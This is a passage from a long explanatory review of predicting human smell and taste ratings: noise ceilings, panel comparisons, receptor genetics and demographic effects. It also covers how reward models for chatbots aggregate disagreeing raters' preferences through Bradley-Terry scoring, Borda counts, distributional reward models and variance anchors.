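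The two photograph datasets gave conflicting results about reversals, and Higashi found no clear reason. For jokes, a simpler method that predicted a person's leftovers directly from those of thousands of other raters did better than the four-number summary. With 50 ratings per person, it gained about 0.10, compared with 0.056 for the reweighting model. People evidently had stable differences in humor that the main model couldn't represent, and the same could be true of smell.

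The four numbers were poor predictors of a person's demographic group. For faces, they explained 71% of the variance in how strongly someone preferred male to female faces. But they correctly predicted which of four groups, defined by sex and sexual orientation, the person belonged to only 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This fits with the toxicity and sarcasm studies, in which a rater's past answers were much more useful than demographic details.

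### Why stable tastes in smell may be hard to predict

Even 200 ratings per person hardly helped with odors. The simpler method that had worked well for jokes gained 0.010. Higashi concludes that the differences predictable from other people's ratings are either small or undetectable in these data. The second possibility is worth taking seriously because a retest correlation of 0.31 is too high for pure noise.

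One explanation is that there were too few raters. A model learns the main ways in which tastes differ by comparing people, and here it had only 55. But one of the photograph datasets showed a gain with only 68 usable raters, and the art dataset kept most of its gain when Higashi reduced it to 129 people. Art is an easy case, though, because a single preference accounted for 64% of the variation in people's weights. If tastes in smell differ in dozens of ways, none of them dominant, a model would need many more people to find them.

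Weak chemical features are another likely cause. Higashi described each molecule by 181 properties that free software computes from its structure. For molecules the model had not trained on, predictions of average pleasantness from these properties reached a correlation of only 0.27. The DREAM teams reached 0.41 for individual pleasantness ratings and 0.71 for the panel's means. Poor features would make it hard to predict how a person would rate new molecules. They don't fully explain the failure on molecules the model had trained on, because it could also learn coordinates for those directly from other people's ratings.

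Part of the stable variance may also not help in this test. Higashi scored predictions by their correlation with one person's ratings, and stretching the scale doesn't change a correlation. So a model that learned exactly how much each person stretches the scale would score no higher.

Many stable differences may be quirks. Suppose someone dislikes a molecule for a reason that applies only to it and perhaps two others. The dislike would recur at every retest and raise the retest correlation. But the person's ratings of a hundred other molecules would not reveal it, and chemical features would help only if the model had information about which molecules belong together. Higashi did not use odor data to train the version with quirks. That version would have helped little anyway, because a person's quirk about an unrated molecule can't be estimated from four numbers unless it correlates with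 something else about the person.

In the DREAM data, Li and colleagues found that giving personal ratings a weight of 0.2 worked better than giving them none. They had each person's ratings of about 400 molecules and used a separate model for each person. Together with Higashi's result, this suggests that a model can learn some personal taste in smell, but that it needs a lot of data from each person.

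### Receptor genes and specific anosmia

The biology of smell gives good reason to expect stable differences between people. Androstenone, a steroid found in boar saliva and human sweat, smells of urine to some people and flowers to others, and some can't smell it at all. Keller, Zhuang and colleagues (2007), in *Genetic variation in a human odorant receptor alters odour perception*, traced part of this difference to a receptor called OR7D4. In laboratory cells, the receptor responded to androstenone and a closely related steroid, but to none of 64 other odors. A common variant of its gene produces a receptor that barely works. People with one or two copies of that variant were, as a group, less sensitive to both steroids and found them less unpleasant.

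A perfume company could learn something about a customer's OR7D4 receptor by having them smell androstenone once. But if the receptor is as selective in the nose as in the laboratory, the company would learn very little about how the customer perceives other smells. Most molecules activate several receptors, so a fault in one matters less than it does for androstenone.

Trimmer, Keller and colleagues (2019) looked for such effects more widely in *Genetic variation across the human olfactory receptor repertoire alters odor perception*. They sequenced the receptor genes of 332 people and compared them with 276 measures of the participants' sense of smell, mostly ratings of the intensity and pleasantness of 68 odorants at two concentrations. Variation in a single receptor was often associated with a change in perception. The researchers confirmed ten of these links by testing the receptors in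 cells, and in eight of the ten, people with a less responsive version of the receptor found the smell weaker. For 15 of the measures, a single receptor's gene combined with ancestry, age and gender explained 10% to 20% of the variation between people.

Those numbers are modest for the best 15 of 276 measures, but genes can explain only the stable part of the variation in a rating. If that part is only about 31% of the total, a factor that explains 15% of the total explains nearly half of what any fixed fact about a person could. The finding for guaiacol, also 15%, therefore looks more impressive.

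In *specific anosmia*, a person with an otherwise normal sense of smell can't detect a particular substance. Such a person may give a panel's most deviant rating of one molecule and ordinary ratings of the rest. Even this condition is not always permanent. In *Ability to perceive androstenone can be acquired by ostensibly anosmic people* (1989), Wysocki, Dorries and Beauchamp repeatedly exposed androstenone to 20 people who couldn't smell it, and ten of them became able to. A difference can be stable enough to pass a retest a week later and still disappear with experience. A company that stores customers' taste profiles would have to update them occasionally.

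### Region, age and gender

A model can infer little about people's taste in smells from facts they can state on a form. Drnovsek, Abraham and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic and geographical determinants of human olfactory perception*, had 909 people in 16 regions rate eight odors on 12 scales, such as "edible" and "medicinal". They then used two methods to summarize each person's ratings as an olfactory perceptual fingerprint.

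The first fingerprint averages a person's departures from the group over all eight odors, so it mostly captures how that person uses the rating scales. Region explained 9.6% of the variance in it, age 1.1% and gender 0.3%. Region mattered most for "intense" (17%) and "aromatic" (15%), and about half as much for "pleasant" (8%). Language may account for some of this effect, because people took part in their native languages and no translation of "aromatic" is exact. Some of the variance explained by region also came from differences in how much people within a region agreed with one another.

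The second fingerprint records how different each pair of odors seemed to a person across the 12 scales. It stays the same if someone rates every odor ten points more bitter, so it is closer to a measure of taste for particular odors. Region explained 8.2% of the variance, age 0.5% and gender 0.3%. Drnovsek and colleagues cite earlier work that linked this kind of fingerprint to people's genes and found it reasonably stable over time. Their own participants rated each odor only once, so we can't tell how much of the unexplained 90% or so is taste. Either way, knowing where someone lives would improve a model's predictions only slightly.

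Even when the average effect is small, the difference on one smell can be large. *Odour preferences of children and adults across four diverse cultures* (2026) reports that average ratings put 11 odors in a similar order in all four cultures, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79 between cultures. But for seven of the odors, people in some cultures agreed with one another much more than people in others did. Fish had the lowest average rating in every culture, but among the Hadza of Tanzania, traditionally hunter-gatherers, that average was 48.5, close to the middle of the scale, with a standard deviation of 47.9.

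On a scale from 0 to 100, the largest standard deviation possible with that mean is 50. So nearly all the Hadza participants must have rated fish close to one end of the scale or the other, with about half at each end. Hardly any of them expressed the indifference that an average near the middle suggests. The ratings may reflect two groups with lasting, opposite opinions, or they may come from people who answer every question with an extreme. Another round of ratings would help to show which.

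### People who rate AI answers

Data on AI systems rarely include a second round of ratings by the same people. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Rieser and Hovy, 2023), a review of research on language data, found that studies seldom report how often raters give the same answer when they rate an item again. Developers more often report agreement between different raters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the people hired to compare answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with one another about which answer was better about 73% of the time.

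That figure limits how often raters can contradict themselves. On average, people agree with themselves at least as often as they agree with others, so the InstructGPT raters would have changed their minds at most 27% of the time. The same reasoning as for smell gives a full split. Code a preference for one answer as +1 and for the other as −1, with the order of the answers random, so that the total variance is 1. If two people agree with probability $a$ and one person makes the same choice again with probability $s$, then

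$$\text{shared}=2a-1,\qquad \text{stable personal}=2(s-a),\qquad \text{noise}=2(1-s)$$

The table applies this to an agreement of 73% between raters.

| Rater makes the same choice again | Shared judgment | Stable personal difference | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% of the time | 46% | 0% | 54% |
| 85% of the time | 46% | 24% | 30% |
| 100% of the time | 46% | 54% | 0% |

The same 73% agreement could therefore come from raters who have no personal preferences or from raters who give the same answer every time. A developer who knows only how often raters agree with one another can't tell whether personal predictions are worth attempting.

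The best evidence on how often people change such choices comes from a different subject. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated the questions in ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial cases, people changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time, and more often when they found the decision difficult. If raters of AI answers are about as consistent, the middle row of the table is closest to the truth. But raters may take less care, because choosing between two summaries matters much less to most people than choosing between two patients.

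The reasons raters disagree also suggest how much of the disagreement is stable. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts disagreements between raters of AI answers into ten types under four headings: unclear requests, the style of the answer, refusals to answer, and mistakes by raters. Most came from causes such as unclear requests and style. Someone who likes short answers or dislikes being refused will probably feel the same way next week, but a mistake is less likely to recur. Disagreement over an unclear request may or may not last, because a rater may read the same request differently the second time.

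If much of the disagreement is about length, detail and caution, preferences among AI answers may be more like tastes in art than tastes in smell. People would differ in a few consistent ways across thousands of answers, and a model could learn where a new user stands from a few dozen choices. A developer can cheaply check whether these differences are stable by sending each rater some of the same comparisons a week or two later, with the order of the two answers reversed.

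## What it means to predict as well as a person

Smell researchers have claimed that one model describes smells about as well as a trained panelist, and that others predict ratings almost as well as the noise in those ratings allows. Both claims rest on correlations, which are easy to misread when ratings are noisy.

### Coming closer to the average than the median panelist

In the odor map study, the network came closer to the panel mean than the median panelist did on 53% of the molecules. The median panelist is whoever ranks in the middle for closeness to the panel mean on a given molecule, so it can be a different person each time. A model can therefore pass this test even if one very good panelist beats it on almost every molecule.

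A panelist's score also depends on whether the panel mean includes that panelist's own ratings. Suppose 15 people rate some smells, each person's ratings have a variance of 1, and any two people's ratings correlate at 0.2. The consensus (the item effects) then has a variance of 0.2, and each person's departures from it have a variance of 0.8. The panel mean has a variance of $0.2+0.8/15=0.253$ and a standard deviation of 0.503.

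A rater from outside the panel has only the consensus in common with the panel mean, so their correlation is

$$\frac{0.2}{0.503}\approx 0.40$$

A panelist's own departures make up a fifteenth of the mean, which raises the correlation to

$$\frac{0.2+0.8/15}{0.503}\approx 0.50$$

The two people are equally good judges of smell. The panelist scores higher only because the test partly compares that person with themselves.

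Now take a model that correlates at 0.5 with the true consensus. That is slightly better than one rater, who correlates with it at $\sqrt{0.2}\approx 0.45$. Because the panel mean is a noisy measure of the consensus, the model's correlation with it is only

$$0.5\times\sqrt{\frac{0.2}{0.253}}\approx 0.44$$

The model predicts better than the outside rater but worse than the panelist. The result also depends on how well the raters agree, as the table shows for the same model and panels of 15.

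| Correlation between two raters | Rater outside the panel | Rater counted in the panel | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.48 |

The model performs equally well in all three rows, but it easily beats an outside rater in the first and loses badly in the last. A developer could therefore make a model look more human-like just by testing it against less consistent people.

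The odor map study probably included every panelist in the panel mean. Lee and colleagues describe averaging each panelist's two ratings and subtracting that panelist's typical profile, but they don't mention leaving anyone out of the mean. Anyone could check this using the notebooks and data they released.

If the consensus included each panelist's own ratings, the panelists had an advantage over the model, and the 53% understates how well the model did. In the example, to tie with a panelist whose ratings are included, a model has to correlate with the consensus at 0.57, as well as the average of 1.9 outside raters would. Averaging each panelist's two ratings removes some noise and lowers the 1.9, but not below 1.5. These numbers are only a rough guide to the real study, which compared profiles of 55 words within each molecule and used cosine similarity, a measure closely related to correlation.

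### The defenders' reply

Wiltschko (2023), in *Science Paper Shows Osmo AI Passes the Sniff Test*, calls the comparison an "Odor Turing Test". He argues that anyone choosing between adding a new person to the panel and using the map's predictions would choose the map. The arithmetic above supports this claim if the model's errors are unrelated to the panelists', because a model that ties with the median panelist is then worth at least one new panelist, and perhaps nearly two.

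The model was also at a disadvantage, because the panelists smelled each sample while the model had only the structure of the molecule named on the label. Lee and colleagues estimate that 31.5% of their samples had significant odorous contamination. A panelist could smell a contaminant and so agree with the rest of the panel about it, but the model had no information about it.

But one or two panelists is a small panel. A company can improve on one person's judgment by asking 14 more people, and in the example the average of all 15 would correlate with the consensus at 0.89. Running the same model 14 more times would give the same answer with the same errors.

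Wiltschko also writes that the model predicted the consensus better than "any single participant" for over half of the molecules. That doesn't follow from beating the median panelist, since nearly half the panel may have done better than the model on those molecules.

The test supports only the claim that the model predicts this panel's average description of molecules new to the model about as well as one or two trained panelists do. It doesn't show that the model can predict what any one person smells. A panelist who can't smell a certain musk and accurately reports smelling nothing gets a poor score, and so would a model that predicted that panelist's answers perfectly. The test counts stable personal differences as mistakes, which makes sense only if the model is meant to learn the average.

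### A fairer test with food

*TasteBench* (Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues, 2026) compared each panelist with a panel mean that excluded that panelist's own ratings. Untrained tasters rated how closely 215 plant-based foods resembled the meat or dairy products they imitate. A model or a panelist had to rank two foods of the same kind, such as two vegan cheeses, in the same order as the panel mean. Guessing would get half the pairs right.

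| Judge | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Median panelist | 65.0% |
| Best model, same pairs | 66.1% |
| Panel of three | 68.5% |
| Panel of five | 72.5% |

The best model combined Gemini 3.1 Pro, a large language model, with a smaller model trained on the food ratings. Its lead over the median panelist is much smaller than the uncertainty in its score, which could plausibly be from 60% to 72%. Thomas and colleagues equate the model with about two panelists, but they base this on its score of 68.3% across all pairs of similar foods, including pairs that no single panelist tasted together. It is fairer to compare the model with a panelist on the same pairs.

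The median panelist is also a low standard here. A quarter of the panelists' scores were no better than guessing, and agreement between panelists was 0.077 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that matches one of these panelists could still be useful, because small food companies often rely on three to five of their own staff to taste new products. But even a panel of three did slightly better than the model.

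### DREAM's theoretical limit

Keller and colleagues made the bolder claim that the accuracy of the DREAM contest models "closely approaches a key theoretical limit". To estimate that limit, they used the 20 molecules that each person had rated twice. For each attribute, they correlated the first ratings with the second across all people and molecules. They treated this retest correlation as the highest score any model could reach, reasoning that no model should predict a person's rating better than that person's other rating of the same smell does.

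They then compared the models' correlations with the retest correlations across the attributes. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.80, and they expected a perfect model to have a slope of 1. The model's correlation differed significantly from the retest correlation only for "burnt". They concluded that the model was close to the theoretical optimum.

The flaw in this reasoning is that a person's other rating is itself noisy, and a model's prediction needn't be. Let $T$ be the variance of everything stable in the ratings and $N$ the variance of the occasion noise. The retest correlation is again the stable share of the variance:

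$$r=\frac{T}{T+N}$$

A perfect model predicts the stable part exactly. Its predictions have variance $T$ and their covariance with the actual ratings is also $T$, which gives a correlation of

$$\frac{T}{\sqrt{T}\,\sqrt{T+N}}=\sqrt{\frac{T}{T+N}}=\sqrt r$$

The *accuracy ceiling*, the correlation a perfect model would reach given the noise in the ratings, is therefore the square root of the retest correlation. It is higher than the retest correlation because a retest compares two noisy ratings, while a perfect model's noiseless prediction is compared with only one. For people's personal departures from the average pleasantness ratings, Higashi found a retest correlation of 0.31, so a perfect model of those departures would reach about 0.56.

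This assumes that the noise has the same variance on both occasions, that the noise on one occasion is unrelated to the noise on the other and to the stable part, and that tastes don't change in between. The ceiling will be too high if people remember their earlier answers. Changes of taste make it too low for a model that predicts ratings from a single session. An estimate from 20 molecules is also imprecise, so a model could appear to exceed even the correct ceiling by luck.

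The table shows how far from perfect a model would be if it reached 80% of the retest correlation, as the slope roughly suggests. The last column compares the variance the model explains with the variance a perfect model would explain.

| Retest correlation | Model's correlation | Actual ceiling | Predictable variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 32% |
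| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 51% |

None of these models is close to the limit. The lack of significant differences is weak evidence that they are, because with only 20 repeated molecules a sizable gap could go undetected. Keller and colleagues themselves wrote that there was "still much room for improving in particular the individual predictions".

The pleasantness data suggest that the retest correlation isn't a limit in practice either. Higashi's figures imply that a person's two sets of pleasantness ratings would correlate at about 0.49, yet the panel mean correlated with individual people's ratings at 0.51. Both figures are rough, but the panel mean ignores personal taste, so it should fall well below any true limit on predicting individuals.

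Still, the retest correlation is a good human benchmark for models of individuals. A model that reaches it predicts someone's rating as well as that person's own previous answer does. A perfume company could then use the model's prediction instead of asking a customer to rate a smell.

### Different ceilings for people and panels

The ceiling also depends on whose ratings the model has to predict. Leaving out scale habits, the stable variance $T$ splits into $A$ for the consensus and $S$ for personal differences. The examples in the table use pleasantness ratings and panels of 49 people, as in DREAM. For pleasantness, Higashi's figures suggest shares of roughly 26% for $A$, 23% for $S$ and 51% for the remaining variance.

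| Ratings to predict | What a perfect model predicts | Ceiling | Pleasantness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's | That person's stable ratings | $\sqrt{\dfrac{A+S}{A+S+N}}$ | 0.70 |
| One person's | The consensus | $\sqrt{\dfrac{A}{A+S+N}}$ | 0.51 |
| The same panel's mean | That panel's stable average | $\sqrt{\dfrac{A+S/k}{A+(S+N)/k}}$ | 0.98 |
| A new panel's mean | The consensus | $\sqrt{\dfrac{A}{A+(S+N)/k}}$ | 0.97 |

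When a model is tested on the same panel that trained it, the ceiling on its correlation with the panel's ratings is the square root of the panel's retest correlation. For a new panel, the ceiling is the square root of the correlation between two separate panels, which is lower because a new panel has different personal tastes. The difference is tiny with 49 people, but with five the ceilings are about 0.87 for the same panel and 0.80 for a new one. A developer who tests a model on the five people whose ratings trained it may therefore overestimate how well it will predict a new panel's ratings.

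The best DREAM models reached 0.41 for individual pleasantness ratings and 0.71 for the panel's means. By these estimates, they explained only about a third of the predictable variance in individual ratings and about half in the panel's means.

Lee and colleagues also treat agreement between ratings as the limit, writing that the panel's retest correlation sets an upper bound on their model's performance. With a retest correlation of 0.80, the ceiling is higher, at about 0.89 for predicting one round of the panel's means and about 0.94 for predicting the average of both rounds. They found that the model scored higher where panelists were more consistent, as one would expect under either bound.

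Thomas and colleagues take 0.825, the agreement between two halves of their panel, as an approximate ceiling. If that is the share of food pairs that both halves put in the same order, and the differences between foods roughly follow a bell curve, a perfect model would order about 91% of pairs the way the full panel does. Its score would exceed 0.825 because the model has no noise of its own and the full panel is less noisy than either half.

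### An audit of molecular representations

Huang and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Predictive Accuracy*, asked whether molecules that are close together in a computer's representation also smell alike to people. They used *representational similarity analysis*, which compares two sets of distances:

1. For each molecule, they averaged people's ratings of intensity, pleasantness and familiarity, and put the three on a common scale. This places every molecule at a point in a three-dimensional space.
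2. They measured the distance between every two molecules in that space. Molecules that people rated alike are close together.
3. They measured the distance between the same two molecules in a computer's representation.
4. They ranked the pairs by distance in each space and correlated the two rankings.

They applied this to the ratings from Keller and Vosshall and from Bierling and colleagues. To see how reliable the human distances were, they randomly split the participants in half 1,000 times and compared the distances from the two halves.

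| Comparison | Keller and Vosshall | Bierling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One half of the participants with the other | 0.743 | 0.855 |
| MoLFormer with people | 0.019 | 0.116 |
| ChemBERTa with people | 0.022 | 0.127 |
| RDKit descriptors with people | 0.039 | 0.033 |
| Morgan fingerprints with people | 0.056 | 0.158 |

MoLFormer and ChemBERTa are neural networks trained on large collections of molecules written as text. RDKit and Morgan fingerprints are conventional methods. RDKit calculates chemical properties, and the fingerprints record which fragments a molecule contains. The fingerprints did best in both datasets, though the results on Bierling and colleagues' data are too uncertain to rank the four with confidence.

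People's average ratings are evidently too reliable for noise to be the main reason for the low correlations. Huang and Sun are right not to call the split-half figures ceilings, because a perfect set of distances could agree with each half better than the halves agree with each other.

These representations could still be useful for prediction despite the audit's results, because the distances it compares depend on every feature, including those unrelated to smell. A representation with one number that predicts pleasantness perfectly and hundreds of irrelevant ones would do badly in this comparison, but a model trained on smell ratings could learn to use only that number.

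Huang and Sun therefore also tested prediction directly. Adding MoLFormer to the two conventional representations left the average error for intensity in Keller and Vosshall's data almost unchanged, at 13.37 points. MoLFormer had seemed to help slightly against a weaker baseline, the RDKit descriptors alone, but that gain disappeared once they included the fingerprints.

None of the four representations was trained on smell, so the results don't apply to the principal odor map. Three attributes also leave out most of what people notice about a smell. Garlic and gasoline could be equally strong, unpleasant and familiar, and would then count as identical.

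The comparison between the two human datasets matters most for the choice of target. On the 63 molecules they shared, the distances in the two datasets correlated at only 0.331 (uncertainty range 0.204 to 0.507). A rough correction for noise, dividing by the square root of the product of the two split-half figures, raises this only to about 0.42. So each group's average was quite repeatable, but the two averages often differed on which molecules were alike.

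Huang and Sun can't identify the cause because the studies differed in participants, procedures and dilutions, among other things. A molecule that is faint in one study may be overpowering in the other. Comparing two halves of one study's participants can't reveal such differences, because both halves smelled the same samples under the same procedure. A model can therefore come close to its ceiling on one panel and still do badly on ratings from another laboratory.

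### Choosing a score for each target

A good score for one target can be nearly meaningless for another, so a developer should choose the test along with the target.

| Target | Test on | Simple method to beat | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Mean ratings by a new panel, ideally from another study | A typical profile for every item, and new raters left out of the mean | Square root of the correlation between two panels |
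| Distribution | New raters' separate answers, with a proper scoring rule | A spread predicted from the mean alone | The score of the true distribution, which a large separate panel can approximate |
| Individual | The person's ratings of new items | The panel mean, adjusted for the person's scale habit | Square root of the person's retest correlation |

The ceilings for the average and the individual apply to correlations. Correlation is suitable if a company only wants to rank molecules, say to choose the 20 most promising ones to synthesize. But it ignores errors in the level and spread of the predictions, so a company that needs to know whether a customer will rate a scent above 60 should use squared error instead. A perfect model that also gets the raters' scale habits right would still have an average squared error of $N$ for one person's ratings and $(S+N)/k$ for the mean of a new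 panel of $k$ people.

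## What reward models learn from people who disagree

Developers usually train reward models on people's choices between two answers, which are easier to make than ratings. Like rankings of smells, these choices aren't affected by differences in how people use a scale, but they don't record how strong a preference is or whether either answer was good. The model has no panel mean to predict, so the meaning of its scores when raters disagree depends on the formula that links scores to choices.

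### The Bradley-Terry formula

The standard formula is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater picks A is

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change the percentages.

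In a reward model, a language model reads the request and the answer and produces the score. Developers train it with cross-entropy, so if a share $p$ of raters picks A, the best predicted probability is $p$, which means

$$r_A-r_B=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The formula treats all raters as having the same scores in mind, with chance explaining why they sometimes choose differently. Suppose instead that two groups want different things:

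| Share of raters | Benefit from A | Benefit from B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 0 | A |
| 40% | 0 | 10 | B |
| Mean benefit | 0.6 | 4 | |

If everyone picks the answer that benefits them more, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and its fitted score is $\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx 0.41$ higher than B's. Yet B's mean benefit is nearly seven times A's. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to give answer A. The scores would be the same even if the minority gained 1,000 from B, because each comparison records only which answer a person picked, however badly they need it.

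If the same people had rated each answer by how much it benefited them, a model trained on those ratings with squared error would have learned the means, 0.6 for A and 4 for B. Training on comparisons can therefore teach a model something other than the panel mean.

A reward model can learn something about the strength of preferences if people with weaker preferences choose less consistently. Suppose each person chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with their benefit from each option as its score. If the majority gains 1 from A, they pick it 73% of the time, while the minority almost always picks B. A then wins 44% of comparisons, so B gets the higher score. This fails when both groups choose very consistently. If the majority gained 3 from A, they would pick it 95% of the time and A would win 57% of comparisons, so A would get the higher score although B's mean benefit would still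 be more than double A's.

### The Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what happens with many answers. They use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the model's input, including who the rater is. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly high-income students, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly helps most users and badly hurts the few who need it.

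Their main theorem says that a Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their *Borda count*, named after a voting rule. Up to a rescaling that doesn't affect the ranking, the Borda count of answer $a$ is its average chance of beating the other $n-1$ answers:

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b\neq a}P(a\text{ beats }b)$$

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a model that can give any answer any score. It also assumes a small penalty on large scores, which ensures that a best fit always exists. No real reward model meets these conditions exactly, so the Borda count describes what such models tend toward.

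A third answer can therefore change the order of the first two. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

With only A and B in the data, A scores higher. Adding C gives B the highest score, though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. A developer can therefore affect which answer scores highest by choosing which answers to compare.

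This has some merit, because the minority placed C between B and A, which is some evidence that they care more about the difference between B and A. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count replaces each person's benefit from an answer with that answer's percentile among all the answers for that person, then averages over people. Strength of preference therefore counts only to the extent that other answers fall between the two being compared. A student who can't afford college without the grant and a student who finds the information mildly useful may both rank the answer about the grant first, and they then count equally.

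The fitted order matches the order of mean benefits if people's departures from the mean are independent and have the same distribution for every answer, so that people disagree equally about all of them. The two orders can differ when some answers are much more divisive than others, which is when a developer would most like to know the mean.

A better algorithm can't fix this in general. If the minority in the first example gained 1 from B instead of 10, the mean benefits would be 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so A would be better. But decisive raters would make the same choices in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons aren't always enough to recover the order of the means.

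Borda counts also reward raters for answering strategically. A rater who wants A to beat B can claim to prefer every other answer to B too. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that using the mean instead gives the most influence to people with the most extreme preferences, which could be dangerous.

### Predicting a distribution of scores

Their remedy is *distributional preference learning*, in which the model predicts a range of scores for each answer. One version predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The probability that A wins is then

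$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. A second version divides the scale into fixed values and predicts a probability for each.

They tested both on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Raters had been told to choose the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, but the models' input didn't include which instruction applied. They then used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a harmful answer from a chatbot, and measured how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The cautious versions in the table score each answer by the 1st percentile of its predicted distribution.

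| Model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed values, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed values, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution helped only when the researchers used its lower end, which roughly halved the standard model's rate but reduced accuracy by two points. The experiment is an easy case because the disagreement came from two sets of instructions that often conflict over the same kind of answer. Differences in taste between raters are probably harder to detect.

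### Cycles and majorities

Several groups have since applied voting theory to reward models. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give the example of three answers in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. This cycle can arise even if every rater is consistent, as when three people rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB. To fit it, a Bradley-Terry model would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A, each by $\ln 2\approx 0.69$. These differences add up to 2.08, but score differences around a cycle must add up to zero. The model's best fit gives all three answers the same score, as if raters were indifferent.

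Dong and colleagues cite a 2025 result that, under general preferences, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of raters grows. They also cite a finding that training on comparisons follows majority choices when one person labels each pair. This is compatible with the Borda theorem because, with one label per pair, every win rate is 0% or 100%, so an answer that wins all its comparisons also has the highest average win rate. But the majority for each pair is then a single person. Work from 2026 changes how much each comparison counts in the Bradley-Terry loss, which can make the ranking follow majorities when these are consistent with one another.

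Their own contribution concerns the numbers a language model uses to represent an answer. A crude representation can't distinguish some answers, so the model must give them the same score. A finer one distinguishes them, but may expose preference cycles that no scores can fit. In experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. The increase in error with further detail must come from limits on the data or the scoring layer, which real reward models also have, because a model with unlimited data and a flexible scoring layer could ignore the extra detail.

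### Small differences and large disagreements

Suppose A and B are compared only once, and the rater picks A. Everyone may find A slightly better and choose almost at random, or 60% of people may strongly prefer A while 40% strongly prefer B. We can't tell these cases apart from one choice.

More raters would show that A wins 60% of the time, but not how strongly each person prefers one to the other. For example, everyone might give A a 5 on a scale from 1 to 9. B might get a 4 from 60% of people and a 9 from the rest, for a mean of 6, or a 1 from 60% and a 6 from the rest, for a mean of 3. A wins 60% of comparisons in both cases, but its mean is lower than B's in the first and higher in the second.

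The Bradley-Terry model assumes that choices are equally noisy for every pair, so it can represent disagreement only as a small difference in score. If half the raters love an answer and half hate it, and it beats a bland answer half the time, the two answers get the same score.

A model with a variance for each answer could describe the difference, but comparisons alone don't determine it. A win rate of 60% only requires the gap between the means to be about a quarter of the combined spread, so the gap could be 0.25 with a spread of 1, or 2.5 with a spread of 10. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that multiplying every mean and standard deviation in a dataset by the same number leaves all the win rates unchanged. Comparing one answer with many others can still show that it is more divisive than they are, but this helps little when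 most answers appear in a single pair.

### Anchors

Fang and colleagues solve the problem with two extra labels per answer, which they call anchors. One says whether the answer is above a low threshold $\tau_1$ and the other whether it is above a high threshold $\tau_2$, which amounts to calling it bad, normal or good. If shares $q_1$ and $q_2$ of the judgments put an answer above the two thresholds, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the points on a standard bell curve with those shares below them, then

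$$\sigma=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad \mu=\tau_1+\sigma z_1$$

If 84% of people put an answer above a threshold of −1 and 16% put it above a threshold of 1, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2, so people disagree about the answer twice as much.

They trained small versions of Llama 3, an open-weight language model, on four datasets in which several raters or AI judges had compared the same answers. The table shows results for two of them. RewardBench is a standard test of whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers, and PPE Preference uses human votes. The anchors in the last row came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, another language model.

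| Reward model | MultiPref: RewardBench | MultiPref: PPE Preference | HelpSteer3: RewardBench | HelpSteer3: PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, soft labels | 71.7% | 59.3% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 75.9% | 57.1% | 77.7% | 60.3% |
| Mean and variance, no anchors | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| Mean and variance, with anchors | 80.4% | 58.2% | 83.8% | 61.4% |

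Adding a variance without anchors made little difference, as the theory predicts. Anchors helped a lot on RewardBench, and Fang and colleagues found that half of them gave most of the gain. The gains were small on people's votes, where the plain model with soft labels did better after training on MultiPref.

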